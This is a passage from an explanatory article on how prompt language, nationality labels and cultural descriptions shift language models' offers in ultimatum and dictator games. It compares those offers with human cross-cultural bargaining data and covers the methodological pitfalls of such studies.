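# How prompt language, nationality labels and cultural descriptions change what language models offer in bargaining games

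## The games, the cues and how a language model is made to play

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which one player divides a sum of money with another. Economists have used them since the 1980s to measure how far people depart from self-interest. More recently, researchers have given the same instructions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and recorded what the models offer. The offers can change when researchers write the instructions in another language or tell the model that it is a Japanese student or a village farmer. How to interpret such a change depends a good deal on the rules of the games and on how the model is made to play.

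### Dividing 100

In the ultimatum game, the proposer receives a sum, say $100, and offers the responder a share. If the responder accepts the offer, they split the money as proposed; if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the dictator game, one player divides the $100 and the other cannot reject the division. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, trace the ultimatum game to Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982 and the dictator game to Kahneman and colleagues in 1986. The players are usually anonymous and interact only once, so neither can earn a reputation or take revenge later.

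Economists work out what a purely selfish player would do by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last, and a responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of $1 or more. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers $1 and keeps $99. (An offer of $0 would leave the responder indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so the proposer couldn't count on acceptance.) In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the offer, so a selfish player offers nothing. People mostly give much more than these amounts in both games.

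But a large ultimatum offer is weak evidence of kindness. Suppose a proposer is dividing $100, and responders accept an offer of $10 30% of the time and an offer of $40 95% of the time. The lower offer earns the proposer an average of 0.3 × $90 = $27, and the higher one 0.95 × $60 = $57, so even a proposer with no kindness would offer $40. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) call the offer with the highest average earnings the income-maximizing offer, and use it to measure how willing a population is to punish unequal divisions.

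Nobody can reject a dictator's offer, so the dictator game measures generosity without the fear of rejection. On this reading, if someone offers 45% as proposer in the ultimatum game and 25% as dictator, 25 points of the ultimatum offer come from generosity and 20 from caution. The subtraction is rough, since it assumes that generosity is the same in both games, but the logic has experimental support. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games with and without real payment. With payment, the two games gave significantly different results, so they concluded that fairness alone cannot explain what proposers offer. They also found that the ultimatum result did not replicate without payment, which complicates applying the comparison to language models, since they are not paid.

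Some studies fit a formula to the choices. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses one from Fehr and Schmidt, in which a player's satisfaction is the money received minus a penalty for inequality. If one player has x and the other has y, the first player's satisfaction is x − α(y − x) when behind and x − β(x − y) when ahead, where α represents resentment and β represents guilt. With $100 to divide, a responder accepts an offer x below half only if x is at least 100α/(1 + 2α), so an α of 0.5 implies a minimum acceptable offer of 25%. A dictator with β above 0.5 gives half, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing, so the formula doesn't explain why many people give 20% or 30%. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates β from the average offer in the ultimatum game. Without a dictator game for comparison, such an estimate may count fear of rejection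 as guilt.

### Asking for one decision or for all of them

In the direct-response method, the experimenter shows the responder one offer and waits for a yes or no. In the strategy method, which goes back to Selten in 1967, the responder says in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, and the proposer's actual offer determines which of those decisions counts.

The strategy method, in which second players decide in advance, yields more data than direct response. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a two-stage game with 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision on, so direct response would have produced five observations of the second player instead of 66. The worry is that people may decide less emotionally when the choice is hypothetical. Of the 29 comparisons the paper collected, 16 found no difference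 between the methods, four found a difference and nine were mixed. But punishment, which is what a rejection amounts to, did appear lower under the strategy method. In one game where punishing cost little, 42% of second players punished a selfish choice they had just seen, and none did so when deciding in advance. A later online experiment with over 8,000 participants, *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, included a simplified ultimatum game and found that the strategy method did not appear to alter the second player's preferences.

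Rejection rates may not be comparable between studies that used different methods. Differences between conditions seem safer to compare, because Brandts and Charness found no case in which a treatment effect appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response.

Many researchers shorten the strategy method to a single question, the minimum acceptable offer. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) uses this question in its model prompts, with $100 at stake. The shortcut assumes that a responder who accepts 30% will also accept any higher offer. But Henrich and colleagues report that in almost half of the small-scale societies in one set of experiments (communities of foragers, herders or small farmers), people became more willing to reject offers as they rose above half. A question about the minimum cannot detect rejections of these "hyper-fair" offers.

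There is little need for the shortcut with a model, because the researcher can open a fresh conversation for each possible offer and nothing carries over from one to the next. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, did this for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and obtained a full acceptance curve. The responder prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) likewise states one offer out of 100 tokens and asks for "Accept" or "Reject". It also tells the model that another participant made the offer and that the tokens have real monetary value. Experimental economists do not allow this sort of deception with human subjects.

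Researchers still need a rule for turning a model's repeated direct decisions into one number. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* uses the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. But its sums run from 2 to 10 in whole units, so when the sum is 2, the only offer between nothing and everything is 50%.

### How a model makes an offer

Researchers usually access a model through a program that sends it a system prompt, which sets the role, and a user prompt, which sets the task. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses very short prompts for the dictator game. The system prompt reads "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The user prompt contains instructions to divide $100 and reply with only a whole number.

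The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. Before the draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "50" a probability of 0.7 and "40" a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 1 these probabilities stay the same, and the average offer is 47%. At 0.7 the probability of "50" rises to about 77% and the average offer to 47.7%. At 0 the program always takes the most likely token, so the average offer is 50%, three points higher than at a temperature of 1 with the same prompt.

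Researchers have no common practice for setting the temperature or mentioning payment. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published studies. For the GPT models, three studies set the temperature at 0, five at 1 and one at 0.7, while two tried several values and saw no significant difference. Leaving each model at its default would still produce different temperatures, since the defaults ranged from 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1 for GPT-4o. Four of the 12 studies wrote a hypothetical payment into the prompt and six did not.

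Next a program has to find the number in the reply, a step known as parsing. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* has the model put its amount in square brackets for this purpose. Some replies contain no number because the model declines to play or explains the game at length without choosing. Wang and colleagues discarded such replies, asked again until they had enough valid ones, and recorded how many they had discarded. Only four of the 12 studies they reviewed reported the proportion of replies discarded. If a model refuses more often in Hindi than in English, the remaining answers may differ between the two languages for that reason alone.

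The form of the question also affects the answers. When Wang and colleagues replaced an open question with a list of options, the answers of all four models they tested changed significantly in about half of the games.

### What a hundred answers are

Researchers commonly give a model the same prompt 100 times and report the average answer. Those answers are draws from a single probability distribution, specific to that model, prompt and temperature. They are not a sample of 100 people, or even of 100 models.

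Aher and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities for "accept" and "reject" equal the shares that an infinite number of runs would produce. A researcher who can see the probabilities therefore does not need to sample. Instead of sampling, Zhang and colleagues compute a weighted average over the valid amounts among the ten most likely tokens.

More runs therefore give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one wording. If answers spread around their average with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 runs fix the average to within about a point (one standard error), and 10,000 runs to within a tenth of a point. With enough runs, a half-point difference between two prompts becomes statistically significant, but it is no larger and still comes from one model under one wording. The spread reflects the temperature setting rather than differences between people, as it would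 in a human experiment, and it nearly disappears at a temperature of 0. For generalising about models, a study of four models with 30 runs each has closer to four subjects than to 120.

Aher and colleagues tried to get variety by changing the players' names. They built 10,000 pairs from 1,000 names and found that the names had consistent effects, so a pair more likely to reach agreement at $1 was also more likely to do so at $4. With their largest model, men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. Human experiments also report differences between men and women, but not uniformly. A model can therefore treat groups differently in a very consistent way without matching how those groups actually behave.

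### Three kinds of cultural cue

A cultural cue is anything in a prompt that points to a culture. The table shows one dictator-game prompt written four ways: without a cue, in another language, with a nationality label, and with a cultural profile. The village in the last row is invented.

| Cue | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, who must take what you give. How much do you give? Answer with one whole number. |
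| Language | Tiene 100 dólares para repartir entre usted y otro jugador, que debe aceptar lo que usted le dé. ¿Cuánto le da? Responda con un solo número entero. |
| Nationality label | You are a Japanese student. You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, who must take what you give. How much do you give? Answer with one whole number. |
| Cultural profile | You live in a village of 150 people who hunt, fish and grow manioc. You buy little of your food, and families share meat with their kin. You have $100 to divide between yourself and another player, who must take what you give. How much do you give? Answer with one whole number. |

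The default offer is the one a model makes when prompted in English without a cue. A shift is the difference between the default offer and the offer under a cue, or between the offers under two cues.

Changing the language of a prompt changes every word at once. The translator has to choose between formal and familiar address, the dollar becomes a foreign currency for many readers, and Spanish could suggest any of some twenty countries. Researchers differ in what they mean by a language condition. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, kept the system prompt in English and added "You speak and bargain only in", followed by Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. A language-identification program confirmed that the models mostly complied. But this instruction names the language in English and may work partly as a label, so it is useful that they also ran a version with the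 instruction in the language's own script.

A nationality label changes only one sentence of the prompt, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Short additions can have large effects. Under a neutral prompt, the small Llama model that Zhang and colleagues studied gave 46.4% in the dictator game; adding "generous" raised this to 49.1%, and adding "selfish" cut it to 22.1%. Those words are close to instructions, but "Japanese" is not, so any shift it causes must come from associations the model learned in training.

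The cultural profile contains the most information and is the hardest cue to interpret. A line about families sharing meat is close to a hint that the player should give. Experimental economists worry about demand effects, where subjects guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly, and a profile could affect a model in a similar way.

Even a prompt without a cue is not neutral. It is in English, and many suspect that models answer it as Western, educated people would. Such people are often called WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic), a term from Henrich and colleagues, who argued that behavioural scientists had been drawing conclusions about humanity from a narrow and rather unusual group. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the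 world's population. Their evidence that WEIRD people are unusual includes results from the ultimatum and dictator games.

Researchers disagree about what those results mean, even for humans. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people in different societies may differ less in their psychology than in how they interpret the odd situation of dividing a stranger's money. This doubt is stronger for a model, which has only the prompt to indicate what the situation is. Its training text almost certainly included descriptions of these experiments, as Aher and colleagues acknowledge, so even a correct answer could be recalled from that text.

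When a cue changes a model's offer, the change may reproduce a human difference, reflect a stereotype or be an artefact of wording. A change that reproduces a human difference should match, in direction and roughly in size, the difference between people from the two populations in the same game. A change that reflects a stereotype would follow what is often written about a group, whether or not its members play that way. An artefact should weaken or vanish when someone rewords the prompt, changes the currency or asks for the number differently.

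## How human offers differ between societies

We can say that a model reproduces a cultural difference only if that difference has been measured in people. For a long time, societies seemed to differ little in how they bargain. In 1991 Roth and colleagues reported ultimatum games with students in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo, with 27 to 30 pairs in each city, and the four groups played much alike. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, describe the usual student pattern. Proposers offer 40% to 45% on average and most often exactly half, and responders reject an offer of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, students give 20% to 30% on average and most often give nothing.

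But nearly all the subjects were university students, and students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots. The first strong sign of this came in 1996, when Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Across 21 pairs, offers averaged 26%, and the most common was 15%. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30%, yet responders rejected only one. Henrich then used the same protocol with graduate students in Los Angeles, who offered 48% on average and most often half. He chose students who knew him and would meet him again, because the Machiguenga also knew him and that might have affected their offers.

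### Fifteen small-scale societies

To check whether one odd result was an accident of a single experiment, twelve field researchers took the games to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders, slash-and-burn farmers and settled farmers. In total, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game once, anonymously, with at least a day's wages at stake. The researchers explained the game with examples, tested whether people understood it, and generally excluded those who did not.

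Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published the first results in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), and the 2005 paper gave a fuller account. Both state that average offers ranged from 26% to 58%, but the table in the 2005 paper runs from 25%, for the Quichua of Ecuador, to 57%. It also revises a few other figures, such as the Aché average, which was 51% in 2001. The table below gives the 2005 figures for eight of the societies.

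| Society | Pairs | Average offer | Most common offers | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (whale hunters, Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20* | 3 of 8* |
| Aché (former foragers, Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40%, 50% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (herders, Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | none made |
| Au (foragers and farmers, Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
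| Gnau (foragers and farmers, Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (farmers, Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50%, 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20%, 50% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (farmers, Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15%, 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

*The experimenter in Lamalera showed responders invented offers instead of the real ones.

Proposers in no society commonly made the smallest possible offer, which is what a selfish player would offer a selfish responder. Responders in about half of the societies behaved roughly as selfish players would, though in some of these they had few low offers to reject. The Aché, for example, made generous offers and rejected none. Among the Tsimane, 47% of offers were for 30% of the stake or less, and responders accepted every one. Hadza offers were also low, but responders rejected 43% of those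 at or below 20%. Societies with similar average offers can therefore differ widely in how often responders reject low ones, which is a good reason to compare both sides of the game.

Fear of rejection doesn't fully explain the offers. Henrich and colleagues used the rejections in each group to estimate the offer that would earn the proposer the most. The average offer was higher than this in every group where they could calculate it, though in about half of those groups the difference was too small or uncertain to be sure of. Dislike of risk seemed a poor explanation, because separate tests of risk preference among the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania did not predict their offers. Henrich and colleagues guess instead that proposers don't know how others will respond, so they offer slightly more than the highest amount they think someone might refuse.

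The researchers ran the dictator game in only three of the societies. The Orma gave 31%, the Hadza 20% and the Tsimane 32%, and few players, if any, kept everything. Ultimatum offers were higher by 13 percentage points among the Orma and the Hadza, and by 5 among the Tsimane. Players added this amount out of caution about rejection, and the small Tsimane gap fits their record of no rejections. The Tsimane offered less than the Orma in the ultimatum game but were about as generous when nobody could refuse.

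### Markets and cooperation

The project tested two explanations for why one society offers 26% and another 57%. The first is the payoff to cooperation, meaning how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside their close family. A Machiguenga family can largely support itself, while the Lamalera hunt whales in canoes with crews of a dozen or more. The second is market integration, which might accustom people to dealing fairly with strangers.

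To rank the societies on each measure, the field researchers stood in a line and compared the people they had studied with those of their neighbours, swapping places until nobody needed to move. They did this before analysing the data. Market integration turned out to go closely with the size of settlements and with political complexity, so the 2005 paper averaged these three rankings into one index. It then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each group's average offer from the two measures:

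average offer = 26.1% + 2.1 × (payoff to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market index)

The Lamalera score 7 and 9 on the two measures, so the formula predicts an average offer of about 52%. Their actual average was 57%. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, for a predicted average of about 34% and an actual average of 26%. The formula ranks the two groups correctly but underestimates the gap between them. The two measures account for 47% of the variance in average offers between groups. The 2001 paper, which used market integration alone instead of the combined index, reported 68%.

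These figures rest on one data point per group and on rankings that Henrich and colleagues call subjective. The regression also cannot separate cause from effect. Trade may teach people to be fair to strangers, or it may spread more easily among people who already are. In reply to a commentator, the researchers conceded that nobody had a good explanation of why markets and higher offers go together.

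The relationship also mostly disappears within a society. In six of the groups studied, people who worked for wages did not make higher offers; the Orma were the clear exception. Among five Tsimane villages in Bolivia, offers differed from village to village but did not vary with distance from the only market town. Some critics found this puzzling. The authors replied that people learn much of their behaviour by copying others in their group, especially successful ones, so trade by a few members could shift everyone's idea of a proper offer. This is plausible, but the games did not test it. These results suggest caution about expecting "buys most of her food" to raise an individual's offer, even if it helps to predict her society's average.

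### Why people refuse more than half

Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers nearly as often as they rejected low ones. A responder who cared only about money would accept such offers, and so would one who only resented getting less than the other player.

The 2001 paper explains this by local gift-giving customs. Across much of New Guinea, accepting a gift, even an unrequested one, creates a debt. The giver can choose when to call it in and may want political support in return, and the receiver has a lower status until then. People therefore worry about large unrequested gifts and often decline them. On this account, players of an unfamiliar game asked themselves which situation it resembled and acted as they would there.

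The same idea makes sense of other results. An Aché hunter may leave his catch outside the camp for others to find, and the camp then shares it out, so an Aché proposer may have treated the money like meat to be shared. The Hadza also share meat, but reluctantly and under pressure, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak it home. In the game, they made low offers and punished each other for them. In Lamalera, where the stake was worth ten days' wages, players may have felt they were dividing a whale.

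Explanations of this kind are easy to find once the results are in, and the evidence for them is mixed. A third game, the public goods game, supports them. Players decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and the Orma immediately called it the *harambee* game, after the collections they hold for schools and roads. Richer households are expected to give more to a *harambee*, and richer Orma did contribute more in the game. They did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which nobody had compared to a *harambee*. On the other hand, most players did not connect the games with anything in their lives, even when the researchers asked them afterwards.

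If the explanation is right, it also explains why nobody rejected an offer in some societies. When the game doesn't remind responders of a familiar situation, they have no rule to enforce and little reason to turn down free money.

### Objections and later rounds

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the 2005 paper with comments from other researchers, several of which concerned how the games had been run. The conditions varied between groups. The experimenter explained the rules to the Aché by comparing the game to sharing out the fat of a hunted animal. The Achuar and Quichua came to play after a call for a *minga*, a gathering for communal work. Players in Lamalera divided packs of cigarettes, to avoid the appearance of gambling. Only some groups received a fee for turning up. One commentator, Sosis, argued that such differences could explain the results.

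Henrich and colleagues answered that the differences in procedure did not match the differences in offers. They also pointed to large gaps between groups tested by the same experimenter with the same procedure. Henrich's own three groups offered 26% (Machiguenga), 34% (Mapuche) and 48% (Los Angeles students). In Ecuador, Achuar proposers offered 43% and Quichua proposers 25%, although the two peoples live together and intermarry, and the experimenter had paired them at random, so both faced the same chance of rejection. This gap is hard to explain by procedure, but the samples were small, with 14 and 15 proposers.

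Another worry was that players were performing for the anthropologist. Gigerenzer and Gigerenzer suggested that people may have treated the experimenter as a third player. But there was no relationship between a group's offers and how long its experimenter had lived there, which ranged from 1 to 75 months. The experimenter's identity could matter, though not in the way the critics had proposed. Henrich had compared four experimenters among the Mapuche in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated as much when the foreign anthropologist ran the game as when a Mapuche man did, but they cooperated less when the experimenter was a Chilean man who was not Mapuche.

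Vernon Smith raised a more basic objection, that even identical rules may mean different things in different places. The researchers accepted this and said they had no decisive evidence that the effect was small. Baumard and Sperber later based their own criticism on a similar point.

The best response to criticism of the procedures was a second phase, in which researchers ran the games again with one script, translated into each language and back as a check. They paid everyone a show-up fee and had them play only for money. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 51%, close to the first-phase range except at the top, and the Hadza and Tsimane played much as they had before. Responders in many of the new sites also refused offers that were too high, so the Au and Gnau were less unusual than they had first seemed.

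Two further papers reported on the later rounds. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly punishment across human societies*, compared 15 populations and added a game in which an onlooker could pay to punish a stingy dictator. People in every population would give up some money to punish unequal divisions, but the amount of punishment varied a great deal, and populations that punished more also tended to give more. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, measured market integration directly, as the share of calories that people buy, instead of ranking societies. Fairer offers were associated with more market integration and, though not on every measure, with membership of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. More punishment was associated with larger communities. A single "fairness"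 score for a society would combine offers and punishment and so hide this difference.

### How much people differ within one society

Large gaps between societies' average offers can hide how much individual offers overlap. In the 2005 data, a proposer's group explained only about 12% of the variance in individual offers. The rest was variation within groups, which age, sex, schooling and relative wealth did not consistently explain. Among the Hadza, players in the largest camp offered 40% on average and those in the smaller camps 27%, although people move freely between camps. This 13-point gap is larger than the gap between the Hadza and Orma averages.

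Groups within rich countries show similar gaps. Students most often give nothing in the dictator game, but Henrich and colleagues report that adults outside universities in industrialised societies give 40% to 50% on average and most often half. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many dictator game experiments, put the average gift at about 28%, much closer to what students give. So a model that gives half might be far too generous or about right for "Americans", depending on which group of Americans it is compared with.

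The Global Preferences Survey covers far more people than any set of games. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global evidence on economic preferences*, questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries on altruism, trust, patience and other preferences. These preferences varied between countries, but varied even more among people in the same country. The survey used questions about giving instead of the ultimatum and dictator games, so its country scores cannot be used directly as target offers.

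Attempts to predict offers from published scores of national culture have had mixed results. Chai, Dorj and Sherstyuk (2018), in *Cultural values and behavior in dictator, ultimatum and trust games*, discuss a 2004 meta-analysis of ultimatum games by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which assigned each experiment the average scores of the country where it took place. Geert Hofstede's scores for individualism and power distance (how far people accept hierarchy) were not related to behaviour in the game. Ronald Inglehart's score for traditional versus secular attitudes to authority had a significant effect on offers. Chai and colleagues criticise the theory behind such tests as loose. Oosterbeek's group expected deference to authority to lower offers, but traditional religious values could just as well make people generous.

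In their own experiment, they scored each player individually, using questions from the World Values Survey. The "group" score measured how far people see themselves as part of a collective, and the "grid" score measured how far social rules govern what they do. They predicted that players with high group scores would offer more in both games and that players with high grid scores would reject more often. The results supported most of the predictions, but more strongly in some games than in others. Scoring individuals seems better than giving everyone in a country the same score, because it can account for differences between people from the same country.

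A 2021 meta-analysis by Cochard and colleagues found that people in richer countries raise their offers more when the other player can reject them, as in the ultimatum game but not the dictator game. Lange, Miniesy and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing norms and negotiations across cultures*, cite it in support of their own results from Germany and Egypt. German students generally offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, while Egyptian students did not necessarily do so. Egyptian women offered Egyptian men less when the men could refuse. How generous people in a country are and how they respond to the threat of rejection are therefore separate quantities, and a simulation could get one right and the other wrong.

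### Does a cue change what people offer?

All these comparisons are between different people, while a researcher who changes a prompt keeps the model the same. The closest human equivalent to changing the prompt's language would be to give bilingual people the instructions in one of their two languages, chosen at random. The projects in small-scale societies could not do this. They translated the script for each site, so language and society changed together. They did find that two groups with mutually unintelligible languages, the Au and the Gnau, played in the same unusual way. But these comparisons don't show whether a bilingual person's offer changes with the language of the instructions.

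The evidence is better for one small feature of language, the word for "I", which Japanese speakers can leave out. Many languages allow this, and some researchers have used it as a sign of a less individualist culture. In *Pronoun drop and prosocial behavior*, He, Riyanto and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 2,000 people, chosen to represent Japanese society, to versions of a paid task similar to the dictator game, with or without the pronoun. Leaving out "I" made people less generous, which was unexpected because earlier work had linked using "I" with less generosity. The researchers warn against using languages as a stand-in for culture. Their result means that in bargaining experiments, a translator's choice about a pronoun can change what people give even when their culture is the same.

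Nationality labels have no exact equivalent in human experiments, because researchers can't assign a person a new nationality. They can, however, make one side of a person's outlook more prominent, which psychologists call priming. Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, did this with 236 participants who played for Chinese yuan. One group did a task meant to make them think as individuals, another did a task meant to make them think as members of a group, and a third did neither.

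| Priming | Average ultimatum offer | Average dictator gift | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectivism | 37.3% | 16.5% | 78.8% |
| Individualism | 37.3% | 14.7% | 72.9% |
| None | 36.6% | 16.6% | 77.9% |

Ultimatum offers hardly changed. Dictator gifts fell by about two points under the individualism task. This difference was not significant in the simple comparison of the three groups (p = 0.10), but it was significant at the 5% level in one regression against the unprimed group. Acceptance was about five or six points lower. Each participant made ten decisions in each role, and the simple comparison counts them separately, so it probably overstates how certain these differences are. If a few words of priming change a person's offer by two points and a nationality label changes a model's by twenty, the model is reacting to the cue in a way that people don't, even if twenty points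 is the correct gap between two populations.

The effect of a cue sometimes depends on culture. Henrich and colleagues cite a public goods experiment in which reducing anonymity made Chinese students much more cooperative but had no effect on Canadians. They also cite one in which changing the game's description strongly affected Japanese students but not Americans. A human benchmark collected under one set of instructions may therefore not hold under another.

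Lange and colleagues studied how people divide money when they know the other player's nationality. They recruited 592 students in Hamburg and Cairo, with equal numbers of men and women at each site. Each player was told that their partner was a German man, a German woman, an Egyptian man or an Egyptian woman. This gave 16 combinations of player and partner, with 37 players in each. Everyone had 100 tokens to divide, worth €5 in Hamburg, and played three versions of the dictator game. The recipient got exactly what the dictator gave up in one version, twice as much in another and half as much in the third.

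The Egyptians gave more than the Germans. Averaged over the three versions, Egyptian men gave 43 tokens and Egyptian women 41, while German women gave 33 and German men 28. Only German women's giving varied significantly with the partner's identity. They gave about 38 tokens to German men and to Egyptian women, 30 to German women and 27 to Egyptian men. This pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it appeared in only one group and each of the 16 combinations of giver and partner had only 37 people.

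In the ultimatum game, some fairly well-off Egyptian students at a private university rejected hyper-fair offers (those above half), as some villagers in New Guinea had. Nearly all the Germans who would accept half would also accept more. Among the Egyptians, acceptance fell as offers rose above half, and only 61% of the men and 66% of the women would accept all 100 tokens. Lange and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian students did not want to feel indebted, even to someone anonymous.

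The players also guessed what their partners would give, and earned extra tokens if they were right. In the standard dictator game, German men expected 24 tokens from Egyptian men and received 43. German women expected 23 and received 38. Egyptian men overestimated German men, expecting 41 tokens and receiving 25. The Germans were therefore wrong about which country's players gave more, at least among men. A model that had learned about Egyptian men from Germans' beliefs could shift its offers consistently and still end up further from real Egyptian players than if it had ignored the nationality label.

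## What models offer when no culture is named

To measure the effect of a cultural cue, researchers need to know what a model offers without it, but language models have no single default offer. In ultimatum games published in 2026, average offers ranged from 2% to 68% depending on the model and the prompt, a wider range than the one between the small-scale societies. Many models favour an equal split, especially in the dictator game.

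### From almost nothing to more than half

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play the ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times, each in a fresh conversation. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share the model would accept.

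| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

GPT-5 mini plays much like the selfish player in economic theory, while the two smallest models give most of the money away. The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Llama 3.3's average offer of 44% is close to what people offer, but with $10 at stake it offered about 92% when playing for itself against another AI and about 20% when advising a user. DeepSeek-R1 offered 27 percentage points more to a person than to an AI, while Gemma 3 offered 24 points less to a person. A prompt that mentions only "another player" doesn't specify whether that player is a person or an AI.

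The strangest offers are hyper-fair ones, which give the other player more than half the money. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig say that these offers reflect the risk of rejection. The models' written explanations are mostly about that risk. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI so that the AI would accept. Araujo and Uhlig had first described the offers as an "altruistic mode" and suspected a side effect of training in which people rate a model's answers for helpfulness.

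This much caution makes little financial sense. If the responder accepts any offer of at least 25%, the threshold Araujo and Uhlig assume for people, a proposer who offers 68% of $100 keeps $32 but could have kept $75. An offer of half would also have been safe, and some people reject offers of more than half. Caution probably doesn't fully explain the models' offers, because some models also give away more than half in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse.

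Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Across 6,832 offers, each chatbot's average offer was between 30% and 47%. Offers were 4 to 25 points higher when the responder was human. The minimum acceptable offer was 11 to 26 points higher when the chatbot acted for a human.

Gu suggests that successive rounds of training have moved models closer to human norms. This is possible, but the comparison can't establish it, because the models differ in size and developer as well as training. The earlier study used mostly small models that run on a laptop, while the later one used large commercial models.

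### When the other player can't refuse

Comparing the two games shows whether a model adjusts its offer to the risk of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They took their ultimatum instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in Northeast Indian villages and adapted them for the dictator game. They used five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and told the model that it already owned either nothing or 493 rupees. Each model answered each version 150 times. The table averages the four stakes up to 20,000 rupees, the range the villagers played for.

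| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1* | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% |
| Opus 4.1* | 4% | 20% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% |
| Indian villagers | not played | 19% |

*The paper's list of model identifiers gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for these two.

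Only five of the ten models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1) offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five don't understand the difference between the games. GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 offered much more in the dictator game. The result for Sonnet 4.5 is less clear, because at 2,000 rupees it gave 20% as dictator and offered 40% as proposer, but at other stakes it gave more as dictator.

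The instructions may explain part of the reversal. Andersen and colleagues wanted low offers so that they could study rejections, and their script told proposers that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most. Both model prompts repeat this advice, but the ultimatum prompt includes a longer argument for why a responder who wants money should accept anything. A model that follows the advice could therefore offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it understood the rules.

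The same advice helps explain why the villagers offered only 19%, far below the usual human average. The models' figures are not quite default offers either, because the prompt gives amounts in rupees and first tells the model to answer as if it were human.

### How strongly models avoid inequality

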